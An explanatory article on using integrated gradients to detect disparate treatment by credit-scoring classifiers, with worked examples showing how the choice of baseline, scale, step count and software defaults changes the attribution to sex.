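# Detecting disparate treatment by a classifier with integrated gradients, and how the baseline changes the result

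## Disparate treatment, attribution and the example used throughout

Integrated gradients is a method for dividing a machine-learning model's output among its input features. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced it for neural networks in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* and tried it on image, text and chemistry models. The same arithmetic works on a model that scores loan applicants, whose features may include the applicant's sex or age. The share of the score attributed to sex or age is a possible measure of discrimination, because it estimates how much being a woman, say, or being 60 raised or lowered a person's score. The method measures these shares from a reference input, called the baseline, which the user has to choose. Different baselines can give very different shares for the same person and model.

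### Scores and thresholds

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into classes, such as loan applicants who will repay and those who will not. It usually turns a person's record (income, debts, age and so on) into a number, called the score, and compares the score with a threshold. The lender accepts everyone who reaches the threshold and refuses everyone else.

Many classifiers compute the score in log-odds and convert it to a probability only at the end. If p is the predicted probability that the applicant will repay, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A score of 0 means an even chance. Positive scores mean repayment is more likely than default, and negative scores mean the opposite. To get from a score F back to a probability, one computes

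p = 1/(1 + e^(−F)).

Log-odds suit an audit because they have no upper or lower limit. Adding 1 to a person's log-odds score multiplies their odds by about 2.7 whatever the starting score, but it changes their probability much more near 50% than near 0% or 100%.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex, race or age, that the law or an ethical rule forbids people to base decisions on. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means that a formally neutral rule has worse results for one group.

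Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, write both ideas as statements about probability. Let y be the decision, z the protected attribute and x the features that are relevant to the decision. There is no disparate treatment if

P(y | x, z) = P(y | x, z′) for any two values z and z′.

In words, two people with the same relevant features have the same chance of a loan, whatever their sex or race. There is no disparate impact if

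P(y | z) = P(y | z′),

which drops x and compares the groups as they come, with whatever differences in income or education they happen to have. Unequal results of this sort can be lawful if the decision-maker has a good enough reason for the rule that causes them.

The working test of disparate treatment by a classifier is whether the protected attribute itself changes the score. A court may require more, because in the United States the concept traditionally depends on intent. Sargeant and Magnusson (2024) stress in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* that direct discrimination, the nearest UK equivalent, requires no bad motive.

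A loan refusal in Finland is a fairly clear case of disparate treatment. In July 2015 the credit company Svea Ekonomi refused a loan to a man who was trying to buy building materials online. He had no record of missed payments, and the company did not look into his income. It relied on a score based partly on his place of residence, sex, age and mother tongue, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*. The system gave each group points according to how common bad credit records were in that group. Men default more often than women, so they got fewer points, and Finnish speakers got fewer than Swedish speakers for the same reason. Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal noted in 2018 that the man would have got the loan had he been a woman. It ruled that the practice was "direct multiple discrimination", as Equinet's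 *Algorithms in credit scoring* reports, and set a conditional fine of 100,000 euros. The statistic about men may well have been accurate, but the practice was still discriminatory because this man lost points for his sex regardless of how he handled his own money.

In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle a Massachusetts case involving alleged disparate impact. In *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2025) objected to Earnest's use of the Cohort Default Rate, the average rate of loan defaults associated with a college. According to the settlement document, the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, until September 2017 the default rate of an applicant's college earned a subscore that fed into the applicant's overall score, and a higher overall score brought better loan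 terms. None of these steps refers to race, and two graduates of the same college would have had the same default rate in their records. The office nevertheless alleged that the subscore penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. Earnest denied the allegations.

Whether disparate impact is unlawful depends on the place and the date. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed it from federal credit rules in April 2026 (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports a lawsuit against the change.

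### Why a gap in approval rates is not enough

Suppose an auditor knows only that a lender approves 50% of the men who apply and 30% of the women. The auditor can't tell from these rates whether the lender engages in disparate treatment, because two quite different lenders could have produced them.

- Lender A approves everyone whose income is above a single cut-off. Of every 100 men who apply, 50 are above it. Of every 100 women, 30 are. The gap comes entirely from the incomes.
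- Lender B has male and female applicants with exactly the same spread of incomes, but it demands a higher income from women. Of every 100 men, 50 clear the men's cut-off, and of every 100 women, 30 clear the women's.

If the women who applied had listed their sex as male, the decision would have been the same for all of them at Lender A but different for 20 of every 100 at Lender B. Of those 100 women, 50 earn enough to meet Lender B's income requirement for men, but only 30 earn enough to meet its requirement for women. The two lenders still have identical approval rates.

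The reverse can happen too. If the women who apply to Lender B earn more than the men, their higher income can offset the higher cut-off, and the lender may approve 50% of each group even though the disparate treatment is unchanged.

Chang and Shokri (2023) point out in *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning* that a gap between groups measures how unequally a model performs, but does not show whether its predictions depend on the sensitive attribute or on other features whose distribution differs between the groups. Grabowicz and colleagues cite the well-known case of graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. The university admitted women less often than men, but women had applied to departments with lower admission rates, and the overall process was judged legal. Sargeant and Magnusson similarly write that statistical disparities carry little legal weight until someone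 has considered the context and any legitimate differences between the groups.

So an auditor who wants to know about disparate treatment has to look at how the score responds to the attribute itself.

### A lender with two inputs

Consider a lender whose model is small enough to check by hand. It computes the score

F(s, u) = −1 + 2u + 0.5s + s·u,

where s is the applicant's sex (0 for a woman, 1 for a man) and u is income on a scale from 0 to 1. The mean income among applicants is 0.4, and 60% of applicants are men. The threshold is 1.0, which corresponds to a repayment probability of about 0.73.

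The score is −1 + 2u for women (s = 0) and −0.5 + 3u for men (s = 1). Men therefore score half a point higher at u = 0, and each unit of income adds 3 points to their score, compared with 2 for women. The larger income effect comes from the term s·u, which is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature on the score depends on the value of another.

Now take a woman and a man who both have an income of 0.8.

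| Applicant | Score (log-odds) | Probability of repayment | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, u = 0.8 | −1 + 1.6 = 0.6 | about 0.65 | refuse |
| Man, u = 0.8 | −1 + 1.6 + 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.9 | about 0.87 | accept |

The flip test consists of changing only the protected attribute in a person's record and recording the change in score. Here it gives 1.9 − 0.6 = 1.3, which means that the model puts the man's odds of repayment at about 3.7 times the woman's. The Finnish tribunal's remark about the refused customer was in effect a flip test on a real decision. (The test changes one entry in a record and leaves the rest alone. It does not estimate what a woman's income would have been had she lived her life as a man.)

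In this model the result of the flip test is 0.5 + u, so it grows with income, from 0.5 at the bottom of the scale to 1.5 at the top. At the mean income of 0.4, a woman scores −0.2 and a man scores 0.7. The lender refuses both, so the decisions don't reveal the difference of 0.9 in log-odds due to sex. A man reaches the threshold with an income of 0.5, while a woman needs an income of 1, the top of the scale.

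### Attribution and the baseline

The flip test covers one feature at a time, while attribution divides a difference in score among all the features at once. Sundararajan and colleagues define an attribution for a model F, an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and a baseline input x′. It is a list of numbers (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the contribution of feature xᵢ to the prediction at x, relative to x′.

The baseline x′ matters a great deal because attributions are measured relative to it. Sundararajan and colleagues justify using a baseline by the way people ordinarily assign blame, which is to compare an outcome with what would have happened without the cause. The baseline represents that absence. For a model that recognises objects in photographs, they suggest a black image. Sex has no such natural zero, because every applicant in the lender's files has one value or the other, and the 0 in the column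 for s means "woman", not "nothing". The auditor therefore has to decide what to compare the person with.

The man with an income of 0.8 has a score of 1.9, while a woman with the same income has a score of 0.6. Their records differ only in sex, so sex must account for the whole difference of 1.3. If he is compared instead with a man on the mean income, whose score is 0.7, the records differ only in income, so income accounts for the whole difference of 1.2 and sex accounts for none of it. Both results are correct. But an auditor who reported only the zero for sex would leave readers thinking that the model ignores sex, when the zero arises only because both records are of men.

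Attribution is harder when the person and the baseline differ in more than one feature. If the auditor compares the same man with a woman on the mean income, whose score is −0.2, the difference to explain is 2.1. The auditor could change her record into his one feature at a time. Changing sex first adds 0.9, and then raising the income adds 1.2. Raising the income first adds 0.8, and then changing sex adds 1.3. Sex therefore accounts for either 0.9 or 1.3 of the total, depending on the order. The 0.4 difference comes from the interaction term, which takes effect only when both features have changed, and any attribution method needs a rule for dividing it. Integrated gradients changes both features together, moving in a straight line from the baseline to the person and adding up the model's gradients along the way.

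### What the auditor needs

A gradient is a set of slopes, one for each input. Each slope measures how fast the score changes when that input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. To compute gradients, the auditor normally needs the model itself, or must at least be able to run altered records through it and estimate the slopes from the resulting scores, which a list of past decisions does not allow.

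The model also needs usable slopes, so Sundararajan and colleagues require it to be differentiable almost everywhere, by which they mean that its output is continuous and has kinks only at a negligible set of points. Neural networks made from the usual components meet this condition, and so does the lender's formula above. A decision tree does not, because its output stays flat and then jumps. The accept-or-refuse decision also fails the condition, because it jumps at the threshold and has a slope of zero everywhere else. The audit therefore works on the score.

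Finally, the protected attribute has to be among the model's inputs. Without a column for sex, the method cannot compute a share for sex, however much the other columns reveal about it. This is a serious restriction in lending, because US credit rules have long barred creditors from considering race or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction (Code of Federal Regulations, 2017), so a lender that complies will usually have no such column in its model. Svea Ekonomi's scoring system did use sex, so an auditor with access to it could have measured how much being male lowered the refused man's score. With a score like Earnest's, an auditor could measure how many points an applicant lost through the default rate of their college, but could not compute a figure for race unless race was an input.

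## How to compute integrated gradients and check the sum

For each feature i, Sundararajan and colleagues define the integrated gradient as

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα,

where F is the model's score, x is the person's record and x′ is the baseline. In words, the attribution is the change in the feature between the baseline and the person, multiplied by the average slope of the score along the way.

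The factor (xᵢ − xᵢ′) is the change in feature i from the baseline to the person. If both have the same value, the change is zero and so is the attribution, however heavily the model relies on that feature. The expression x′ + α(x − x′) is a point on the straight line from the baseline (α = 0) to the person (α = 1). The term ∂F/∂xᵢ is the slope of the score at that point with respect to feature i, and the integral averages this slope over the whole line.

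### Why the slope at the person is not enough

It would be cheaper to take only the slope at the person's own record and multiply it by the change in the feature. Sundararajan and colleagues show how this can fail with a function of one input,

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x),

where ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. This function climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 2. The output has risen by 1, and since there is only one input, that input must account for the whole rise. But the function is flat at x = 2, so the cheap method gives 2 × 0 = 0. Integrated gradients averages a slope of 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half, which makes 0.5, and 2 × 0.5 = 1.

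This flattening is usually called saturation. For example, a lender's score could stop rising once income passes some level. The slope with respect to income would then be zero for a rich applicant, even if income was the main reason for their high score.

### The running example by hand

Take the woman with an income of 0.8 from the lender's files, whose record is (0, 0.8) and whose score is 0.6. Let the baseline be a man on the mean income, (1, 0.4), with a score of 0.7. On the line from him to her,

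s = 1 − α and u = 0.4 + 0.4α.

The lender's formula was F = −1 + 2u + 0.5s + s·u. Its slope with respect to sex is 0.5 + u, which equals 0.9 + 0.4α along this line. The average of α between 0 and 1 is 0.5, so the average slope is 1.1. Sex changes by 0 − 1 = −1, so the attribution to sex is −1 × 1.1 = −1.1.

The slope with respect to income is 2 + s, which equals 3 − α on the line and averages 2.5. Income changes by 0.4, so its attribution is 0.4 × 2.5 = +1.0.

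The two attributions add up to −0.1, which is the difference between the scores, 0.6 − 0.7. The scores are nearly equal only because the woman's higher income makes up for most of what she loses by being a woman. The attribution to sex, −1.1, is halfway between the results of the two flip tests an auditor could run, −0.9 at the man's income and −1.3 at the woman's, because integrated gradients splits the 0.4 from the interaction equally between sex and income.

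### The same calculation in software

Few real models allow an exact integral, so software replaces it with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues divide the line into m equal steps and average the slopes at the end of each step:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × (1/m) × Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ.

With m = 4, the points are at α = 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The slopes with respect to sex are 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, with a mean of 1.15, so sex gets −1.15. The slopes with respect to income are 2.75, 2.5, 2.25 and 2, with a mean of 2.375, so income gets 0.4 × 2.375 = +0.95. More steps bring both attributions closer to their exact values.

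| Steps (m) | Sex | Income | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.30 | +0.80 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −1.15 | +0.95 | −0.20 |
| 20 | −1.11 | +0.99 | −0.12 |
| 100 | −1.102 | +0.998 | −0.104 |
| exact | −1.1 | +1.0 | −0.1 |

The row for m = 1 uses only the slope at the woman's own record, so it is the same as the quicker method from earlier. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that, with a baseline of zeros, this one-step version is an older technique called gradient × input.

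The last column checks completeness, the property that the exact attributions add up to the score at the input minus the score at the baseline. An auditor can compute that difference by running the model twice, then compare it with the sum of the attributions. Here the difference is −0.1, and the sum misses it by 0.1 at m = 4, by 0.02 at m = 20 and by 0.004 at m = 100. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the approximation within 5%, and they advise developers to run the check and add steps if it fails. For a highly nonlinear translation model, they needed 100 to 1,000 steps.

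The percentage error in the sum can mislead when the attributions nearly cancel, as they do here. At m = 20 the sum is 20% off its target, but the attribution to sex is within 1% of its exact value. It makes more sense to compare the gap (0.02) with the attribution that matters to the audit (1.1) than with a total close to zero.

The result also depends on where in each step the software measures the slopes. Using the midpoint of each step instead of its end makes the example exactly right for any m, even m = 1. At m = 4, the slopes with respect to sex are 0.95, 1.05, 1.15 and 1.25, which average 1.1. This works because both slopes change at a constant rate along the line, so errors in the first half of each step cancel errors in the second half. For most neural networks the slopes change unevenly, and even a midpoint sum only approaches the right total as the number of steps grows, as *IG-Lens*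 (2026) notes.

Kinks cause errors even with sophisticated rules. Captum's *Integrated Gradients*, the documentation of a widely used library for PyTorch models, lists five rules, with Gauss–Legendre quadrature as the default. This rule uses unevenly spaced points with unequal weights, and Captum describes it as the fastest to converge. In one of the library's examples, the score stays flat for the first third of the line and then rises. The exact attributions are 3.333 and −1.333. With 100 steps, the software returns 3.343 and −1.337, and reports a gap of 0.0057.

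Attributions can pass the check and still be wrong, because errors in different features can cancel. For example, if the score is x² − y², the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 1), the exact attributions are +1 and −1. A single step with the slope at the input gives +2 and −2, which are double the correct values but still sum to 0, the difference in score. A simple safeguard is to double the number of steps and see whether the attribution to the protected attribute changes.

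### Log-odds or probability

The attributions above explain the log-odds, F. An auditor could instead explain the predicted probability of repayment, p, by replacing F with p in the formula. The slope of p with respect to any feature is the slope of F times p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.09 when p is 90% and about 0.01 when p is 99%. The probability therefore saturates near 0% and 100%, where small changes in F have little effect on it.

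The probabilities are about 65% for the woman and 67% for the baseline man. In probability, sex gets about −24 percentage points and income about +22. Now suppose both are existing customers, and the model adds 4 to every existing customer's score. Both probabilities rise to about 99%. The attribution to sex in log-odds is still −1.1, but in probability it shrinks from 24 points to about 1. An auditor who looked only at probabilities might conclude that the model barely uses sex for existing customers, although it still lowers a woman's odds by the same factor.

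The smaller figure is also valid. If the lender sets interest rates according to the predicted probability, one percentage point may be close to the woman's actual loss. But to test whether the attribute moves the score at all, log-odds are safer, because a high or low starting score doesn't shrink the effect. The choice of scale matters less for the sign. Because p(1 − p) is always positive, the attribution has the same sign on both scales if the slope with respect to sex keeps the same sign along the whole line.

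Recent papers differ on whether to explain a model's probability or the score that is converted into it. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation*, train classifiers to have similar attributions whichever protected group supplies the baseline. They explain the log-odds because, they say, this avoids saturation and gives more stable attributions. *Vision-based Deep Learning Analysis of Unordered Biomedical Tabular Datasets* (2026) also uses the unconverted score. *IG-Lens*, which divides a language model's output among its layers, explains the probability. In tests on image classifiers, *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that methods based on integration did better with unconverted scores. Images are very different from loan files, so this is weak evidence for an audit.

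Unconverted scores can saturate too. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) tracked such scores along the line for 2,500 images in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*. In one network, Inception-v3, the score completed 90% of its rise, on average, in the first 28% of the line. Yet the remaining, nearly flat part produced attributions about 2.5 times as large in overall magnitude as those from the first part. Large positive and negative contributions from different pixels cancelled in the total, so the completeness check would not have revealed them. Miglani and colleagues recommend plotting the score and its slopes along the line, which takes little effort for a handful of tabular features.

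### Classifiers with one output per class

Many classifiers have a separate output for each class, say z_repay and z_default, and turn these into probabilities with the softmax function. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, show that adding the same function of the input to every output doesn't change the probabilities but can completely change the slopes of each output. An auditor who applies integrated gradients to a single output can therefore get different attributions for two models that make identical predictions. They conclude that integrated gradients should use the probabilities.

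Their objection is serious for an audit. Suppose the lender's network computes

z_repay = −1 + 2u and z_default = −0.5s − s·u.

The difference z_repay − z_default equals the lender's score, so every applicant gets the same probability as before. But z_repay does not contain s, so an auditor who explained z_repay alone would find zero attribution to sex for every applicant and every baseline. With two classes, the auditor can avoid this without switching to probabilities by explaining the log-odds, z_repay − z_default, because anything added to both outputs cancels. Captum accepts any modification of the model's function, so the auditor can pass it one that returns this difference.

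The auditor should also explain the same class for everyone. An example in *IntegratedGradients*, Seldon's documentation for the Alibi library, instead explains the most likely class for each record. The woman with an income of 0.8 will probably repay, so the software would explain her probability of repayment. A woman on the mean income has a score of −0.2, so it would explain her probability of default. With a man as the baseline, being a woman would then get a negative attribution for the first woman and a positive one for the second, although it lowers the probability of repayment for both. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark on tabular data, keeps the class fixed along each person's line, which preserves completeness but does not make the attributions comparable between people.

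### What the software does by default

Captum, Alibi, the Keras library Xplique (*Integrated Gradients*) and the R package innsight (*Integrated Gradients*) all use 50 steps and a baseline of zeros by default. For the lender, a baseline of zeros is a woman with no income. With this baseline, the woman with an income of 0.8 gets 0 for sex and +1.6 for income. The sum is correct, since 0.6 − (−1) = 1.6, but the result doesn't show how the model treats women. The man with the same income gets +0.9 for sex. Their scores for sex differ only because women are coded as 0 and men as 1.

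The number of steps varies more outside these four. Interpreto's *Integrated Gradients*, for language models, defaults to 10. Google Cloud recommends starting at 50 and increasing the number until the sum is close enough, but allows no more than 100. According to TensorFlow's tutorial, an accurate result can take thousands. *AGOP-IxG* uses 50 steps and takes the slope at the end of each, which in the running example would give a sum of −0.108 instead of −0.1.

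Libraries also differ in which output they explain by default. Captum and Alibi explain whatever the model or function returns, which for many classifiers is a probability. Xplique uses the last layer but recommends the one before softmax. innsight and Interpreto use the scores before conversion to probabilities. An auditor who runs the same model through two libraries may therefore get attributions on different scales.

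Captum can report the gap in the completeness check for each person, under the name "convergence delta". The option is off by default, so the auditor has to request it. The gap can be zero even if Captum computes no attribution for sex. This can happen when the user passes the sex column as an additional argument, a type of input that Captum leaves out of the attributions. Captum keeps such an input at the person's own value all along the line and, according to its source code, at both ends of the check.

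### Models that the method does not fit

Integrated gradients works with neural networks, logistic regression and support vector machines, according to *Integrated Gradients vs SHAP*, a Fiddler guide co-written by Ankur Taly, one of the method's inventors. Some networks need an extra step because they convert each category into a list of learned numbers, called an embedding. Slopes have to be computed for the embedding because the category's code number has no meaningful slope. For words, the guide recommends computing an attribution for each number in the embedding and adding them up, keeping the signs. An auditor could treat a coded column for sex or ethnicity the same way.

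Random forests and boosted trees are unsuitable for integrated gradients because they combine many decision trees, so their output has flat pieces and jumps like that of a single tree. Suppose such a model scores men 0.7 higher than women at every income, with the jump at s = 0.5. If an auditor estimated slopes numerically between a man and a woman with the same income, nearly every slope would be zero, and so would the attribution to sex. The scores would still differ by 0.7, so the completeness check would show a gap of 0.7 that more steps could not reliably close.

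For these models, Fiddler recommends Tree SHAP, which uses the tree's branches instead of slopes. Miglani and colleagues also mention Generalized Integrated Gradients, a 2019 extension that handles certain models with jumps and is intended for fields such as financial services.

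## The axioms and what they guarantee about a protected attribute

An auditor can't check an attribution against a right answer, because there is no independent record of how much sex contributed to a score. Sundararajan and colleagues had the same difficulty with images. The tests they considered could not distinguish errors in the attribution method from errors in the model, so they started from axioms, properties that any reasonable method should have. An axiom is useful in an audit because it holds for every model and applicant that meet its conditions. For a binary attribute such as sex, however, those conditions exclude some important cases.

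### The six axioms

Sensitivity (a) requires that if the person and the baseline differ in exactly one feature and have different scores, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. The man and the woman with an income of 0.8 are such a pair, so sex can't get an attribution of zero. The quick method that uses only the slope at the person's own record lacks this property because of saturation.

Sensitivity (b), also called the dummy axiom, requires a feature to get zero attribution if the model's function does not depend on it. A lender whose formula never uses the sex column is therefore safe from a false finding, even if the women who apply earn less than the men. By contrast, *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) found that some methods based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, can give non-zero attributions to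 features the model never uses.

Implementation invariance requires that two networks receive identical attributions if they give the same output for every input, even if they are built differently. A lender therefore can't reduce the attribution to sex by rewriting its model in a form that computes the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues show that two older methods, DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation, violate this axiom on a pair of small networks. The axiom applies only to the function the auditor explains, so it does not make it safe to explain just one of a classifier's two outputs.

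Linearity requires that if a score is a weighted sum of two models' scores, its attributions are the same weighted sum of the two models' attributions. Suppose a lender takes 70% of its score from a model that ignores sex and 30% from the formula in the running example. The woman whose attribution to sex was −1.1 would then get 0.3 × (−1.1) = −0.33. Linearity also lets an auditor split an attribution among the terms of a formula. Her −1.1 consists of −0.5 from the term 0.5s and −0.6 from the interaction s·u.

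Completeness, the property behind the check on the sum, means the attributions can be read in log-odds. An attribution of −1.1 to sex means that sex accounts for −1.1 log-odds of the difference between the input's score and the baseline's.

Symmetry preservation applies to symmetric features, meaning two features whose values can be swapped without ever changing the score. If the two features have equal values in the person's record and equal values in the baseline, they must get equal attributions. For example, suppose a lender adds one point for male homeowners. When the auditor compares a male homeowner with a baseline of a woman who rents, sex and home ownership must each get half a point.

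### Why the attributions add up

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus: integrating a function's slope over an interval gives the function's total change. Let

g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′))

be the score at a point on the line from the baseline to the person. When α increases slightly, every feature moves at once, so the chain rule gives the slope of g as

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∂F/∂xᵢ,

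with each ∂F/∂xᵢ measured at that point on the line. Now integrate both sides from α = 0 to α = 1. The left side becomes g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′). The right side becomes the sum of the integrated gradients.

Sensitivity (a) follows from completeness because integrated gradients attributes nothing to a feature with the same value in both records. If only one feature differs, it must get the whole difference in score. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) point out in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that completeness alone would not be enough, because some other method might assign the difference to a feature that had not changed. When the baseline differs from the person only in sex, the attribution to sex therefore equals the gap that the flip test measures, which is the theory's strongest result for an audit.

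The proof of completeness needs a slightly stronger condition than the original paper stated. Sundararajan and colleagues assumed that the score is differentiable almost everywhere, but Lerma and Lucas (2021) show in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* that kinks can still lie along the line over which the method integrates. For example, max(x₁, x₂) has a kink wherever x₁ = x₂, which is a negligible part of the plane but includes the entire line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Lerma and Lucas prove completeness for functions of limited steepness that are differentiable at almost every point of the integration line.

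Such a line is easy to construct with binary features, because several of them can go from 0 to 1 together. Let h be 1 for homeowners and 0 for everyone else, and let the score be max(s, h). A programmer could write this as ReLU(s − h) + h or as ReLU(h − s) + s, which are the same function. Software usually treats the slope of ReLU at zero as 0. When a male homeowner is compared with a woman who rents, the first version therefore attributes the entire one-point difference in score to home ownership, and the second attributes it all to sex. Implementation invariance doesn't prevent this, because the exact attributions don't exist on this line. The weights of a trained network will rarely line up so exactly, so this is more a reason to be careful with hand-written scoring rules.

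### Other paths, and how economists divide costs

The straight line is only one way to get from the baseline to the person. A path method follows some route γ(t), with γ(0) = x′ and γ(1) = x, and gives feature i the amount

∫₀¹ [∂F(γ(t)) / ∂xᵢ] × γᵢ′(t) dt.

The scores of the man with an income of 0.8 and the baseline, a woman with the mean income, differ by 2.1. Three integration paths between them each divide this difference differently among the features.

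| Route | Sex | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Change sex first, then income | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Change income first, then sex | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Straight line (integrated gradients) | 1.1 | 1.0 |

Economists had already used this calculation to divide shared costs. When several towns build a reservoir together, for example, F is the cost of meeting their demands for water, and each town's attribution is the amount it pays. Integrated gradients is the cost-sharing rule that Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974, with the baseline in place of zero demand.

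An alternative rule, Shapley–Shubik, changes the features one at a time and averages the results over every possible order. In the table it would also give 1.1 and 1.0, the averages of the first two rows. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) show in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* that the two rules agree whenever the score is a sum of single-feature terms and simple products of different features, as is true of the lender's formula.

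Integrated gradients and Shapley–Shubik can give different results for other formulas. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of F = min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), where the score rises from 0 to 1. On the straight line between them, the features are α and 3α, so x₁ is always the smaller one. The slope is therefore 1 with respect to x₁ and 0 with respect to x₂, and integrated gradients attributes the whole increase to x₁. Under Shapley–Shubik, if x₁ changes first, the score stays at 0 until x₂ changes, so x₂ is credited with the increase. If x₂ changes first, x₁ is credited instead. Averaging the two orders gives each feature 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result.

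The choice matters more if x₁ is sex and x₂ is income. Let s be 0 for women and 1 for men, and let u be income. With the score min(s, u), every woman scores 0 and every man scores u. For a man whose income is 0.8, with a woman who has no income as the baseline, the straight-line path is s = α and u = 0.8α, so the score equals income all along it. Integrated gradients therefore attributes 0.8 to income and 0 to sex, while Shapley–Shubik attributes 0.4 to each. Yet a woman with the same income as the man would score 0. A neural network could easily contain this rule, because min(s, u) equals u − ReLU(u − s).

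The min function also shows that attributions can change abruptly. With a baseline of zeros, x₁ gets all of the attribution at the input (1, 1.01), but x₂ gets all of it at (1, 0.99). Lundstrom and colleagues prove that integrated gradients can be this unstable in networks with ReLU or max functions, so two nearly identical applicants could get very different attributions to sex. They also prove a limit on how fast the attributions can change in models whose slopes change gradually.

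### Is integrated gradients the only suitable method?

Sundararajan and colleagues made two claims of uniqueness, both of which turned out to need extra conditions. The first is that path methods are the only methods that satisfy implementation invariance, sensitivity (b), linearity and completeness. The second is that integrated gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry.

The claim about path methods relied on a theorem from cost sharing, where higher demand never lowers the total cost and nobody is charged a negative amount. A classifier's score, however, can go down as well as up. Lundstrom and colleagues found a counterexample with F = x₁x₂. If x₁ is income and x₂ is sex (0 for a woman, 1 for a man), then a woman with income 1 and a baseline woman with income 0 both score 0. An indirect path between them changes the baseline woman's sex to male, raises income to 1, and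 then changes sex back to female. The income step adds 1 to the score and the last step subtracts 1, so income gets +1 and sex gets −1. This method satisfies all four axioms, but it attributes −1 to sex even though both people are women.

Lundstrom and colleagues excluded such detours by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which says that no feature may get a negative attribution if the score never falls as features move from their baseline values towards the person's values. The only methods left are then averages over monotone paths, on which each feature moves in only one direction. Shapley–Shubik is one of these averages, so the axioms still do not single out integrated gradients. Lundstrom and colleagues also found the same flaw in a later uniqueness claim by Sundararajan and Najmi.

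Lerma and Lucas disproved the claim about symmetry by constructing a method that follows the straight line when two features have the same starting value and the same ending value, and a curve in other cases. The symmetry axiom restricts the path only when that condition holds. They admit that the method is artificial and see no reason to use it. Still, sex and income seldom meet the condition. In the comparison above, sex goes from 0 to 1 and income from 0.4 to 0.8, so the axiom would allow a curved path.

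Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025) close this gap in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* by adding affine scale invariance. This axiom requires that changing a feature's units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, not change the attributions, provided that the model, the person's record and the baseline are all converted. Rescaling can turn any two records that differ in every feature into (0, 0, …) and (1, 1, …). Symmetry requires the path between those two points to be a straight line, and scale invariance extends this result to all other records. Integrated gradients is therefore the only monotone path method that satisfies both axioms.

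Scale invariance matters for sex because the coding is arbitrary. Recoding men as 0 and women as 1 doesn't change the attributions if the auditor recodes the baseline too. But if the auditor keeps the software's default baseline of all zeros, the recoding changes the baseline from a woman with no income to a man with no income. For the woman with an income of 0.8, the attributions then change from 0 for sex and +1.6 for income to −0.9 for sex and +2.0 for income.

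Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove three other sets of conditions that lead to integrated gradients alone.

- Linearity, completeness, scale invariance and non-decreasing positivity are enough if the method also satisfies proportionality. This applies when the score depends only on the sum of the features. With a baseline of zeros, each feature's share must then be proportional to its value. That is sensible for an applicant's three debts, but less so for sex and income.
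- Linearity, completeness and sensitivity (b) are enough if the method also satisfies symmetric monotonicity (for ReLU networks, in an adapted form). Roughly, a feature with a steeper slope everywhere between the two records must not get a smaller attribution per unit of change.
- For smooth functions, it is enough to fix how the method divides products of powers and to require that it behave consistently when such products approximate the model. Integrated gradients divides a product in proportion to the exponents. With a baseline of zeros, s·u² gives one third to sex and two thirds to income, whereas Shapley–Shubik gives each of them half.

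These are good reasons to prefer the straight line once the auditor has picked a baseline, but they don't help the auditor choose one, because every theorem takes the baseline as given. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves think it unlikely that any attribution method is best for all purposes. Sarpong and Commey agree that the theorems strengthen the case for integrated gradients but that the method still depends on assumptions.

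### When sex gets zero but still changes the score

Sensitivity (a) no longer applies once the person and the baseline differ in two features. An invented scoring formula shows what can go wrong:

F(s, u) = s(1 − 2u).

Every woman scores 0, and a man scores 1 − 2u, where u is income scaled from 0 to 1. Being male therefore raises the score at low incomes and lowers it at high ones. The baseline is a woman with no income, (0, 0), who scores 0. The applicant is a man with the highest income, (1, 1), who scores −1.

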